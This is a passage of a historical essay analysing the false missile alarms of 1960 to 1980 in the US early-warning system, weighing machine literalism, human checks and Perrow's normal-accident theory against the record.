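Smith therefore wanted his colleagues to call these proofs "relative consistency" proofs instead of proofs of correctness. Specifications and programs both depend on a model, a simplified picture of the world that leaves most things out, and the proof does not test that model against the world.

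The Thule radar's method of measuring distance worked for missiles but made the Moon appear just as close. Suppose the specification had required the computer to raise the alarm whenever enough echoes appeared at the distance of a missile. A programmer could have proved that the program met this requirement, and the proof would still have been valid while the Moon was setting off the alarm.

Proofs of program correctness were also far from practical. In 1985, Smith put their limit at programs of several hundred lines, while GAO had counted more than 10 million instructions in NORAD's 427M system.

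Smith did not think the designers had necessarily been careless. He asked his audience to imagine writing a complete specification for a refrigerator. It would give the temperature, price and volume, but probably nobody would think to add that the refrigerator must not throw projectiles when someone opens the door. People reading a contract fill such gaps with common sense, which computers lack.

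The Moon is a slightly awkward example for Smith, because it is a familiar object and engineers in Trinidad had bounced signals off it with a prototype radar earlier that year. Later incidents are better evidence. Satellites set off alarms at Thule and in Alaska, and in 1979 the Mount Hebo radar reported a rocket body as a missile. In each case the radar detected a real object and the system misclassified it. Smith mentioned neither case, but they support his closing prediction that "there will always be another moon-rise".

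His account of the false alarm at Thule is less reliable than his reasoning. He credited common sense for the outcome, including the thought that Khrushchev was in New York, whereas the official histories credit the absence of predicted impacts. This matters for his argument because the same warning system produced both the alarm and the impact predictions. One part of the system raised the alarm to its highest level because of the echoes, while another part, which needed a plausible trajectory to predict an impact, produced no predictions. The system's model was too simple to prevent the false alarm but good enough to help people reject it.

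Smith's main point has lasted. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies software accidents, later wrote in a column that virtually all of them stem from unsafe requirements. The blogger egdaylight compares her column with Smith's paper. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* concludes that nuclear command systems should use as little software as possible and exclude any technology, including AI, that engineers can't show to be safe.

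### Which alarms were cases of literalism?

Literalism means a machine does exactly what people built or told it to do in a situation where they would have wanted something else. The moonrise alarm is the usual example, but the later alarms are harder to describe this way.

In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), the computer scientist Alan Borning attributed the moonrise alarm to an incomplete specification, the November 1979 alarm to human error, and the June 1980 alarms to a hardware failure combined with bad design. He considered specification mistakes the most harmful kind, because designers have to foresee every situation the system might encounter. The table below applies the test of literalism to his three cases and some lesser-known ones.

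| False alarm | What went wrong | Literalism? |
|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | The designers had made no provision for the Moon | Yes |
| Mount Hebo, October 1979 | The radar system classed a rocket body as a missile | Yes |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Simulated data entered the live system | Partly |
| Radar and satellite tests, March 1980 | Test data passed as real | Partly |
| NORAD, May and June 1980 | A chip failed, and line tests looked like attack reports | Not the chip, but partly the message design |

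Even the Thule false alarm was not purely a case of a machine following its design too literally. If McManus, the technician who later worked there, was right that the flood of echoes overwhelmed the computer, the computer also lacked the capacity to do what its makers intended. But the radar did treat the Moon's echoes as coming from much nearer, as its design required.

In November 1979 the 427M system processed a simulated attack and sent it out as a warning. Apparently nothing in the data allowed the system to recognise the attack as simulated. This was a milder kind of literalism than at Thule. The designers may have had a good picture of a Soviet attack, since the simulation was convincing, but they wrongly assumed that all data reaching that part of the system came from the sensors.

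Smith and Borning disagree about how the data got into the live system. Smith wrote that an operator had mounted a training tape on a spare computer, which took over automatically when the main one developed a problem. Borning wrote that somebody fed a test tape into a computer that, through human error, was connected to the live system. Either account is possible, but NORAD's investigators never established the cause, so both are more definite than the evidence allows, and Borning's attribution to human error is doubtful.

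Labeling the simulated data would have been an obvious safeguard, but a machine that relies on a label will make a mistake whenever the label is wrong. In the alarm of 6 March 1980, for example, a wrongly set switch sent out test data as real.

The chip that failed in 1980, by contrast, was not designed to turn zeros into 2s, so it falls under Samuel's exception for malfunctions. The literalism was in the rest of the system, which accepted the altered messages and displayed them as attacks. According to *Computer Mishaps Lead to Search for Failsafe Software*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of his book, the writer Ivars Peterson blamed the designers, not the chip's manufacturer or the Air Force, because they had tested the line with fake attack messages and left out error detection. Borning allowed that the alarms could count as design errors for much the same reason.

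Borning also observed that a computer usually gives no sign when it has exceeded its limits. On 3 June the system displayed, as it would any other report, the absurd report that 220 missiles had already landed.

Engineers could guard against a whole class of hardware faults at once, because a parity check can catch a changed digit even if nobody knows which chip will fail. They had no comparable check for things missing from the system's model. At Thule they dealt with the Moon after it had caused an alarm, and then with the satellites after they had caused more.

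Borning pointed out that routine operation soon exposes a problem like the moonrise false alarm, as it did at Thule after only five days. He was more concerned about faults that would appear only under the strain of an international crisis, since nobody could safely arrange enough crises to test for them.

### Reporting an attack and starting a war

Schaefer wrote in *‘Launch On Warning’*, published in the magazine Science for the People, that recent computer errors had come "dangerously close to triggering a chain of events leading to nuclear war". Borning was just as opposed to trusting computers with decisions about nuclear war, but he judged that the United States had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles. He reasoned that people had had enough time to notice the errors, and that a second kind of sensor was very unlikely to show the same false attack at the same time.

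The alarms have a serious weakness as evidence for Wiener's fear. None of the machines chose an action or could fire a weapon. They also did not learn, and Wiener wrote mainly about learning machines. In November 1979, the 427M system did no more by itself than send a false warning to other command centers. People sent up the fighters, and in June 1980 people ordered the bomber crews to start their engines. Only the President could have ordered a nuclear attack. The alarms are therefore fairly good evidence that machines can be too literal, but not of what happens when a literal machine acts before anyone can stop it.

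Wiener's comparison with ataxia suggests that a machine can shape a decision even when a person makes the final choice. Officers in a command post can't see missiles and rely on a display, which determines what question they have to answer and how urgent it is.

The best evidence for the reply is what happened at SAC on 3 June 1980. The duty officer gave the order to alert the crews, but the standing instructions left very little to decide, so in practice the crews started their engines because of a false number on a screen. SAC later required the officer to check the direct sensor feeds first. Under that rule, the same number would probably not have led the crews to start their engines.

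The reply goes too far, though, if it implies that the officers had to rely on their displays alone. They also had sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment, and they used it to reject the warning. The machine strongly influenced the first response on 3 June but had much less effect on the final judgment.

The protection this distinction offers depends on how long people have to judge. Smith argued that people should be uneasy about a plan for a computer to decide within seconds to annihilate Europe, and uneasy for much the same reasons about giving a person the same few seconds. He suggested negotiating treaties to slow the weapons down. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an essay named after Smith's last line, describes the opposite attitude among supporters of launch on warning, who admitted that a person could not do the job but assumed that a computer could.

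Borning describes a proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin for a system much closer to the one Wiener had feared. If American submarines ever became vulnerable, the United States would prepare to launch about 50 land-based missiles as soon as satellites detected a massive attack. The country's leaders would still have to judge whether such an attack was really under way, but everything else would be decided in advance. The missiles could take off unarmed and receive a coded command to arm in flight.

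Garwin calculated that a random signal was very unlikely to match the launch code. Even if 1,000 stray signals arrived every minute, he wrote, they would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it "most misleading" because it left out everything else that could go wrong. A false report of an attack could lead the President to send a genuine code. The plan also gave up the rule that radar should confirm what the satellites reported. Launching the missiles unarmed would not have removed the danger, since the Soviet Union might have seen 50 missiles coming and fired back.

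## The case that human checks worked as intended

The officials responsible for the warning system were much less worried about the false alarms, because each time computers had reported an attack that was not happening, people had noticed and stopped the response before it went far. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, made this case to President Carter after the alarm of November 1979 and again in June 1980. Senators Hart and Goldwater accepted most of it, and General Hartinger, NORAD's commander, defended the system before Congress in 1981.

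None of them set out the whole argument in one place, but it comes to this:

1. A warning system sensitive enough to miss no launch will sometimes report an attack that isn't happening.
2. The designers knew this, so they put people between the warning and any response.
3. In every false alarm, those people found the error.
4. Whatever the forces did in the meantime protected them and could be undone.
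5. No false alarm ever led to a missile attack conference, the call that would have brought in the President.

If all this is true, the alarms were equipment faults that the system as a whole handled as it should.

### Were false alarms unavoidable?

The infrared satellites best show why a sensitive system produces false alarms. Hart and Goldwater explain that the system compares the heat the satellites detect with records of earlier Soviet launches. If it accepts only very close matches, it may miss a real missile. If it accepts looser matches, it overwhelms the officers with irrelevant reports.

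Real launches caused alerts too. Brown told Carter on 13 June 1980 that the Soviet Union carried out about 50 to 60 test launches a year. Duty officers quickly dismissed most of them because the missiles were heading somewhere harmless, but a few looked threatening long enough that SAC alerted its crews or started engines. Carter could therefore expect some precautionary alerts even if every computer worked perfectly.

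This explains the thousands of routine conferences but not the best-known alarms. No sensor had detected an attack in November 1979 or June 1980, so less sensitive satellites would not have prevented them. The senators claimed more broadly that such a complex task was bound to produce some erroneous data. That is a reasonable forecast but a poor excuse for these alarms, because an error check on outgoing messages would have caught the false 2s, and NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the simulated attack reached its live displays. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that some false alarms would get through however well the engineers did their work.

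### Where people came in

Brown wrote in his November report, in the White House papers of Odom and colleagues, that the system's design lets human judgment "override computer mistakes". The State Department gave the NATO allies almost the same assurance. That judgment depended on what the officers could see, and according to the Department of Defense memorandum of 7 June 1980, the boards that displayed NORAD's computer output also displayed reports from the sensors. Brown wrote that because there were no sensor reports, the duty officers knew from the beginning that each alarm was probably false.

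Bartholomew compared the computer to a burglar alarm and said it had no direct part in a decision to retaliate. The senators wrote that the country depended on computers but was not controlled by them. They concluded that, in a real sense, "the total system worked properly", because the people in it had prevented any irrevocable reaction.

The record before 1979 seemed to support the view that human checks worked. Carter asked about false alarms after visiting the NMCC, and Brzezinski (1978) passed on Brown's answer in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*. There had been seven since BMEWS began operating in 1960, the last in December 1976, and each time NORAD's commander had rated his confidence in the warning as "no". Seven is surprisingly low, since satellites alone had caused enough alarms at the northern radars in 1961 for engineers to modify the equipment. Brown probably counted only alarms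 serious enough for the commander to formally assess.

Few warnings got past the duty officers. According to the senators' figures, officers held 3,850 missile display conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980 but only four threat assessment conferences.

The call that Odom joined on 3 October 1979, one of the four, is a harder test of the human checks than the alarms in which the sensors detected nothing. A radar had detected a real object, and NORAD was wrongly confident in the warning, but the Pentagon's duty officer still held back.

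The alarm of 6 June 1980 also supports the defenders, because the officers recognised within minutes an error that NORAD's software trap had missed.

### Catching errors and preventing them

The defenders were much better at predicting that people would catch false alarms than at preventing them. Brown had assured Carter that the November alarm could not happen again, and in March 1980 Hartinger wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. The National Security Archive calls his confidence misplaced, because the failed-chip alarms began less than three months later. That judgment is a little unfair to Hartinger, who was writing about the November fault, not every possible fault, but an official who had read only his letter would not have expected three more false alarms by early June.

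In July 1980 Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert, and wrote that they must keep their confidence in "the human element".

Hartinger's testimony in May 1981, as The Christian Science Monitor reported it, supports the case less than his position would suggest, because the improvements he cited were mostly about preventing errors. Richard DeLauer's statement to the House Committee on Government Operations the next day is more useful. He quoted a June 1980 press release in which the Pentagon said officers had quickly recognised the false warning because neither the sensors nor the main computer had shown an attack.

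Brown had an obvious reason to be reassuring in his memorandum of 13 June, which gave advice on answering questions about the alarms. He claimed more than anyone could have known when he wrote that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause, and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information.

The memorandum of 7 June is better evidence of what he believed. It was top secret, and in it he told Carter that they should be "brutally honest internally" while making the repairs with as little publicity as possible. He called the situation very serious and said the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers, but he still wrote that the human safeguards had worked well.

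The November report did not entirely reassure Carter, who wrote on it, "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately", according to *National Security Policy*, a collection of documents from the State Department's Office of the Historian. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, called the report an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and complained that he could not work out what had happened. Brown took the lack of a missile attack conference to mean that officers had settled the matter at the right level. Carter evidently thought that an alarm too minor to need his decision could still be important enough to report to him at once.

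### Why SAC started the engines

The engine starts of June 1980 look like the weakest part of the case, because SAC reacted to numbers that no sensor supported. Brown and Senators Hart and Goldwater defended the order to start engines. The senators called it "a prudent step" and wrote that SAC's commander must have the authority to take such modest measures. Senior civilian and military leaders would have had to take many more steps before any bomber left on an attack mission.

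A little arithmetic shows why the order could be sensible even if the officer thought the warning was almost certainly false. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *L* the harm of losing the bombers on the ground, and *c* the cost of starting the engines for nothing. Starting them makes sense when

*p* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / *L*

Suppose losing the bombers would be 100,000 times as bad as a needless engine start. The crews should then start their engines whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1 in 100,000. The numbers are invented, but this is roughly the logic of Brown's remark that SAC took these steps even when it knew the data were ambiguous.

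By the same reasoning, the President would need to be nearly certain that an attack was real before launching missiles. A mistaken launch would start a nuclear war, so *c* would be enormous. The defense of the engine starts therefore does not justify launch on warning.

The argument depends on *c* being small. Brown supported this by comparing the alerts with the armed airborne patrols of the 1950s and 1960s. He wrote that starting engines on the ground fell far short of those patrols and was not even the beginning of a retaliatory attack. By this argument, an occasional false start was an acceptable consequence of a safer routine.

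The comparison is fair for accidents, since a parked bomber can't crash with its weapons on board. It is less convincing about how an alert might look to the Soviet Union, because a sudden change in readiness, unlike a constant patrol, isn't routine. Brown also recognised that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one, and he was determined to prevent that.

According to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs sent out new procedures on 12 and 27 June. These barred commands from raising their readiness or moving forces because of computer-generated data, unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. SAC's duty officer had followed the rules in force at the time, so the new orders don't make the officer's actions wrong. But they weaken the claim that the system had worked as it should, since the Chiefs changed one of its rules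 nine days after the first engine start.

### The argument about hair triggers

More than forty years later, the senators' report became useful in another dispute. Critics of American land-based missiles say they are on a "hair trigger" because the President could launch them so quickly on a warning that a false alarm might start a war. One of these critics, the former Secretary of Defense William Perry, knew the alarms at first hand. He was a Pentagon official in 1980, and Brzezinski told Carter that Perry had been chosen to lead a major review of the system after the false alarm of 3 June.

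Peter Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* (Senate Armed Services Committee), uses the senators' findings to argue against Perry. Huessy, a defense consultant who supports keeping the missiles, considers the claims of a near miss "greatly exaggerated". He emphasizes the finding that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. He adds that no one he had spoken to in nearly 40 years of nuclear seminars knew of a warning that had led a President to consider using nuclear weapons.

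Huessy also argues that the United States doesn't rely on launching its missiles quickly. Two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, and enough American forces would survive for the President to wait, assess the damage and then respond. He cites a 1999 press conference at which Robert Bell, a White House official, said that the country had no launch-on-warning strategy and never had.

Bell is right that the 1980 report contradicts the more dramatic accounts of the June alarms. But the report is much weaker evidence about the missiles, because the senators wrote about warning computers and bombers and said very little about how quickly the United States could launch its ICBMs. According to the National Security Archive (2019), there were hints in the early 1980s that launching on warning or under attack had become embedded in Pentagon policy, and the Minuteman missiles stayed on high alert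 after the Cold War. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bell, because the Pentagon could have kept the option of a quick launch without relying on it.

But Huessy accepts that the United States might consider launching early in one case, a massive attack on the homeland and its ICBMs. He thinks such an attack very unlikely, but NORAD's displays showed one on 9 November 1979. In that alarm, protection came from the two-sensor rule and from the officers who saw that the sensors had detected nothing, since the general policy of waiting would have offered little.

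### What would count against the view

A critic can object that officials could say a system "worked as intended" after any failure short of war, if starting engines, launching fighters, and calling a conference after NORAD had dismissed the warning all count as success.

The best reply is that the claim can be tested. If the checks work, a false report should appear in some places and not others, depending on where the fault is, and the people who can compare those places should be the ones who notice the error.

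| False alarm | Source of the error | What the design predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | One coastal radar | No other sensor confirms the track | No second radar confirmed it, and the NMCC held back |
| 9 November 1979 | NORAD's computers | Posts with direct sensor feeds notice first | SAC and the NMCC noticed within a minute, and NORAD after about a minute |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | The multiplexer | Missiles appear at other posts, but not at NORAD or on the direct feeds | This is what officers saw |

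Brown's case would be much weaker if officers had believed the computer when the sensors showed no attack, or had called the President into a conference about an attack that no sensor had detected. It would also be much weaker if the satellites and radars had reported the same false attack, or if anyone had taken an irreversible step. Brzezinski's story of nearly calling Carter, if entirely true, would also weaken it, because the false warning would have almost reached the President without a missile attack conference.

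Nobody seems to have written these predictions down in this form before the alarms, and the difference between "within a minute" and "about a minute" in November is too small to prove much. But Brown made the general claim in writing in November 1979, when he told Carter that separate warning paths had given people the basis for correct decisions. The June alarms came from a different fault in a different device, so he could not have fitted his claim to them, and people again used the separate paths to find the error.

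The officers' perfect record against false alarms does not show that they would have recognised a real attack, because there was none to test them. Officers who dismissed every warning would have had the same record. These officers did not dismiss every warning, since they called threat assessment conferences about the rocket body in October and the Soviet submarine missiles the following March.

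The predictions show that officers with their own source of data could catch errors in NORAD's computers and communications. That is a narrower claim than Brown's promise that people would catch every false alert. His promise is harder to defend when the error is in the source itself, as it was with the satellite test data of 6 March 1980. Officers recognised that data at once, but only after being given three days' notice of the test.

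## The case that the whole organisation was the hazard

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1984, updated 1999) that some systems will eventually fail badly because of the way their parts affect one another, even if every part has a backup and the operators behave sensibly. On this view, it is a mistake to focus on one part of the warning system, whether by blaming the machines or by trusting the officers.

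### Complexity and coupling

Perrow described systems by two properties. One of them, interactive complexity, means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and the operators may not be able to see. One of his examples is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. Oil leaked through the gash into the pump room, seeped past the packing around a shaft into the hot engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew had felt only a slight jar and had no way of knowing that the scrape had given the oil a path to the engine room.

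Tight coupling means a process has very little slack. One step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, and the operators can't pause the process or improvise a substitute for something that breaks, so any safeguard has to be built in from the start.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to sort out a mistake. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts mostly interact in predictable ways. Perrow expected the worst trouble in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants, and his chart groups military early warning with them. He called accidents in these systems "normal" because he thought they were inevitable, though not necessarily frequent.

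Safeguards can't fully solve the problem because they are also parts of the system. Perrow wrote that two or more small failures can interact, defeating the safeguards and mystifying the operators. Adding more safeguards may create new kinds of accident. Perrow's publisher gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

### What Perrow wrote about missile warning

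Perrow was less worried about missile warning than its place on his chart would suggest. The officers dealt with so many false indications from the atmosphere, birds and space launches that he thought the system probably "has its responses worked out quite well". He believed the alarm of November 1979 supported this view.

He also saw an advantage in the separate sensors. A summary by the programmer Dan Bricklin, reproduced in *Normal Accident Theory* (iang, 2004), presents missile warning as Perrow's example of independent, redundant systems that give operators plenty of information. Officers could also look at intelligence about what Soviet forces were doing, but this was a weaker check because the Soviets might have been reacting to a false alarm of their own or to American movements.

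Perrow was more critical of the messages NORAD sent out. He compared them to a valve at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in March 1979. The operators there knew the command the automatic system had sent to the valve, but not what the valve had done. In June 1980 NORAD's staff likewise knew what they had set their equipment to send, but not what it was sending.

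Perrow also offered a likely reason why the line-test message looked like an attack report with zeros in it. The designers may have wanted to be sure that a message in that form could get through. This is sensible, because a test in another format shows that the line is open but is weaker evidence that a real warning would arrive intact. If he was right, NORAD lost a little of that assurance when it changed the format.

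### Safeguards as a source of alarms

The June alarms fit the theory better than any of the others. For the crews to start their engines, four things had to be true at once:

- A chip was changing some of the zeros to 2s.
- The line test had a space for the number of missiles.
- NORAD could not see its outgoing messages.
- SAC's rules told the duty officer to alert the crews on any indication of an attack.

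None of these would have done much harm alone. For instance, a stray 2 in a message with no field for the number of missiles would have been a minor communications error.

The line test was meant to make the system safer, as were several other things that caused trouble. The simulated attack of November 1979 was part of a test of new computers. The threat assessment conference of 3 June was meant to end the incident, but it led Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post, which Hart and Goldwater describe as part of the conference's "ongoing reaction". This is a small but clear case of tight coupling, because once the officers had started the sequence, its next step followed even though the reason for it had gone.

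The search for the fault caused the alarm of 6 June. Borning, like Perrow, notes that NORAD left the system in the same configuration until the error recurred, with the lines to the other command posts still live.

The second alarm is an imperfect example of a normal accident, because NORAD was hoping to see the error again and nobody could have been very surprised when it recurred. The command could have moved its live traffic to the backup computer before the experiment, as it did afterwards, although the backup gave its staff fewer displays. The alarm therefore looks more like the result of a poor choice between two risks than of an interaction nobody could have foreseen.

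### Sagan's test of two theories

Other researchers had studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar operations that were dangerous but had very few serious accidents. They developed high-reliability theory, which holds that a well-designed and well-managed organisation can run a hazardous technology safely. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the theory's main prescriptions: leaders must put safety first, people close to a danger must have the authority to respond, and the organisation needs backups, constant training and the habit of learning from near misses.

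Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (Sagan, 1993). He examined the near misses, including the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, as well as the absence of accidental nuclear war, which seems at first to favour high reliability theory. He later gave the National Security Archive several of the military papers on those alarms, including General Hartinger's letter and NORAD's chronology of the June events.

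The two theories lead to different expectations about missile warning:

| Question | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do backups and checks make the system safer? | Yes, if they are independent | They also add complexity and new faults | Separate sensors exposed errors, but a line test and a software test caused them |
| Who should decide? | People close to the danger | Complexity calls for local judgment, tight coupling for strict orders | SAC's duty officer followed a fixed rule, while the Pentagon's used judgment in October 1979 |
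| Does safety come first? | It can, if leaders insist | It competes with other goals | NORAD asked for a separate test computer and did not get the money |
| Does the organisation learn? | Yes, from accidents and near misses | Only to a limited extent | NORAD repaired the known faults, but nobody had kept records of minor ones |

Sagan's view was closer to Perrow's. According to the National Security Archive, he saw the false warnings as symptoms of deeper problems in the design of the command system. He thought defense officials were reluctant to admit this and preferred to blame a 46-cent chip or a person who had inserted the wrong tape. He also argued that they had persuaded themselves the system was "foolproof".

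This criticism is largely justified for November 1979. The story of the wrong tape came from Pentagon briefings, but NORAD's investigators never established that anyone had made a mistake. On 28 November the State Department told the NATO allies by telegram that the procedures had proved "effective, fast and correct", although Hartinger did not report on the investigation until the following March. The telegram's drafters were also trying to reassure the allies, so they had a strong reason to sound confident.

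The criticism is less fair for June 1980. According to the National Security Archive, the Pentagon blamed "faulty message design" as well as the chip, which amounted to admitting a fault in the system, though the chip's price was more newsworthy. Sagan also lacked documents that have been declassified since he wrote, as Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) points out. In one of them, Harold Brown warned President Carter that an unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert. Brown evidently thought the equipment could fail, but he came close to calling the people foolproof.

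Some of the repairs dealt only with the last accident. After November, NORAD worked on keeping test data out of the live system, which did not protect against a faulty chip. The separate test center received funding only after the kind of alarm it could have prevented. But the error checks that NORAD added after June were much more general, because they could catch a corrupted message whatever the cause.

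A better test of the repairs is whether they made the system simpler. The test center had no electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain, and the new line-test message had no place to report missiles, so each removed a path by which a false attack warning could spread. Other repairs added paths: the improvements Hart and Goldwater list include a temporary bypass for a 20-year-old device that was itself an alternate route for messages, and software to switch automatically from one main computer to another. These were reasonable precautions against a breakdown, but they also added parts that could fail.

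Perrow thought that some complex systems could be improved. He wrote that better organisation and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled.

### Shulman's complaint about complacency

On 16 November 1979, a week after the alarm, one official, Marshall Shulman, wrote in a memorandum on the reply to Brezhnev that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". The memorandum, published by the National Security Archive, was addressed to Secretary of State Vance, but somebody drew a line through the text and it is unclear whether Vance saw it. Shulman had also noticed that the standard procedure did not provide for telling the Secretary of State about an all-out attack.

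Whether false alerts were rare depends on what one counts. Brown's figure of seven between 1960 and 1976 averages less than one every two years. Threat assessment conferences were more common. According to the National Security Archive, the Mount Hebo radar had set one off only five weeks before the November alarm. A false warning in June 1978 had led to that year's third conference. Those cases involved a radar misreading an object or a mistake at a single site. Alarms as serious as the one in November seem to have been much rarer, though it was not the first. The moonrise alarm of 1960 had also reached the highest level on NORAD's display, although without any predicted impacts. Shulman was therefore right about false alerts in general, but his remark is harder to defend if he meant only the most serious ones.

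The charge of complacency is harder to test. The missing records of computer faults are consistent with it, as is Brown's assurance to Carter that the November alarm could not happen again. Brown's June 1980 memorandum calling the situation very serious does not fit the charge, but he wrote it after three more alarms.

Shulman doesn't seem to have thought the checks had failed. In the reply he drafted for Brezhnev, he wrote that the safeguards worked reliably. He had reason to reassure a foreign leader, but he could have believed this and still thought that the people responsible for the safeguards had become too relaxed about having to rely on them.

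### Can the theory explain any outcome?

Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because a supporter can call a disaster a normal accident and explain the absence of one by saying that such accidents are rare. Sagan's near misses are also hard to interpret, because they can serve as evidence of either luck or strong defenses.

The theory predicts that a normal accident will involve several small failures that interact in an unexpected way and confuse the operators for a critical period. The June alarms fit this description fairly well, although the officers knew within minutes that the attack was false and were confused only about the cause. The Thule alarm fits badly because the main problem was a single omission, the failure to account for the Moon. The Mount Hebo alarm also fits badly, because one radar misjudged one object. The November 1979 alarm may fit, but nobody knows how the data got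 into the live system.

The false alarms also fit poorly with Perrow's account of tight coupling. He wrote that when a complex system is tightly coupled, a failure can't be limited to one part and will bring down larger parts of the system. The false alarms did not spread that far. Officers stopped them by making telephone calls and checking the sensor displays, and a tightly coupled system should lack that kind of slack.

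Coupling probably varied from one stage to the next. It was very tight between a warning at SAC and the order to start engines, but much looser between starting the engines and an attack, because senior leaders had to make several more decisions. Perrow allowed for this when he wrote that complexity is a matter of degree, but a single point on his chart can't show this variation.

According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, argued that safeguards such as confirming an attack weakened once the option of launching under attack became part of war planning in the late 1970s. If so, the alarms of 1979 and 1980 might understate the danger, because they never reached the later stages of the response, where the margin for error was shrinking.

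*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026), which proposes an alternative to both theories, credits Perrow with identifying characteristics that increase risk. It treats tight coupling as a cause of complexity, which gives designers a reason to work on the coupling first. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* takes a similar middle position. It credits conservative engineering with keeping any false alarm from leading to a loss, but blames major accidents elsewhere, such as the Fukushima nuclear disaster, at least as much on management as on technology.

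### How much NORAD learned

The National Security Archive infers that "something had been learned" from November, because NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the false attack appeared on NORAD's own displays in November, but in June those displays correctly showed no missiles, so NORAD had no reason to launch fighters whatever it had learned.

The President's airborne command post is a better example. It took off in November, taxied into position on 3 June and, according to the White House memorandum, did not move on 6 June. The alarm of 6 June also ended without a threat assessment conference. By then the posts had an open telephone line and had seen almost the same false numbers three days earlier. They had clearly learned to recognise this error. Some SAC crews started their engines on both days in June, so SAC had not yet changed its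 response.

In a later article, Perrow wrote that systems are good at avoiding errors when they have experience of operating at full scale in the critical phase, collect information on errors, and have close contact with elites (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018). Air travel does well on the last point because company heads and members of Congress fly often.

NORAD could learn, but it had fewer ways of learning than an airline and depended more on frightening mistakes. Its officers had handled thousands of routine conferences but never a real attack, nobody had recorded computer faults before June 1980, and senior leaders rarely took part in the conferences.

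### When backups help

The remaining objection is that redundancy, which Perrow and Sagan distrusted, exposed most of the false alarms. Direct sensor feeds exposed those in November and June, and in the Mount Hebo case the Pentagon's duty officer held back because a second radar had not confirmed the warning. Thule is the exception, because there was no second sensor to consult.

Perrow praised the independent sensors, so he did not object to all redundancy. But he also quoted an engineer who, discussing a space probe whose safety circuit had drained its power, warned that more redundancy means more chances of setting something off by accident. Both points can be right, because the effect of a second source depends on the rule for using it.

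Suppose two independent feeds each show a false attack on two days a year:

- If either feed is enough to alert the crews, they will start their engines for nothing about four times a year.
- If both feeds must show an attack on the same day, the expected number is 2 × 2 / 365, or about once in 91 years.

The numbers are invented, but SAC's old rule was of the first kind, so every extra source of warning was another possible cause of a false start. The two-sensor rule is of the second kind, so after June 1980 the extra sources mostly helped to prevent false starts. However, under the stricter rule a failure in either feed could hide or delay the warning of a real attack.

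The calculation also works only if the feeds are really independent, which the matching displays of November 1979 were not.

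## Did people judge independently, and in time?

The three readings differ first on what the officers contributed. If the officers could only repeat what the machines showed them, or found the error after the time for a decision had passed, Wiener's fear was justified even though no war followed. If they had evidence of their own and used it quickly, Brown and the senators had good reason to trust them. Someone who blames the whole organisation would expect officers to know an alarm is false while the procedures continue anyway.

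### How long the officers took

The times below run from the first false display, except those for June 1978 and March 1980. Those two run from the start of the conference, because Odom did not record when the first report came in.

| Alarm | First doubt | Formal dismissal | Action in between | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 5 October 1960 | Unknown | Unknown | None in the official histories | No predicted impacts |
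| PARCS, 21 June 1978 | From the beginning | 7 minutes | Threat assessment conference | PARCS came too late in the order of detection to be first |
| Mount Hebo, 3 October 1979 | Unknown | Unknown | Threat assessment conference | A silent second radar, and the time of impact passing |
| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | Under 1 minute | 6 to 8 minutes | Conference; fighters and the President's command post take off | Satellites and radars that had detected nothing |
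| Kuril Islands, 14 March 1980 | Unknown | 5 minutes | Conference; SAC changes its readiness; the President's command post starts to roll | The missiles came down in Kamchatka |
| Failed chip, 3 June 1980 | Within 3 minutes | 15 minutes, then 29 | Crews start engines; conference; Pacific command post takes off | Direct sensor feeds and NORAD's own display |
| Failed chip, 6 June 1980 | Almost at once | 3.5 minutes | Crews start engines; routine conference | The same, and an open telephone line |

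Where anyone recorded doubts about an alarm, they arose quickly. Dismissing the alarm took longer, and the sources differ on what counts as a dismissal. For November 1979, the range runs from Brown's figure, in the papers of Odom and colleagues, to the Air Force Historical Foundation's figure in *November 9, 1979*. For 3 June, the time of the first doubt is Brown's estimate. *3/6 June False Indications* gives the times of two dismissals, NORAD's assessment and its later formal report.

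Whether this was fast enough depends on what a slow answer would have cost. A false alarm always exposes itself in the end, because no warheads arrive. The danger is that a President might launch missiles before then. Analysts at RAND, a research institute, estimated in 1975 that the land-based Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision, according to the National Security Archive. Satellites gave perhaps 27 minutes of warning of an ICBM attack, so a President who wanted the missiles out of their silos in time had about 20 minutes to decide. Against that limit, the answers came as follows:

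- NORAD's first all-clear on 3 June, at 3 minutes, left 17 minutes to spare.
- The officers' judgment in November 1979, at 6 minutes, left 14.
- NORAD's assessment on 3 June that the data were false, at 15 minutes, left 5.
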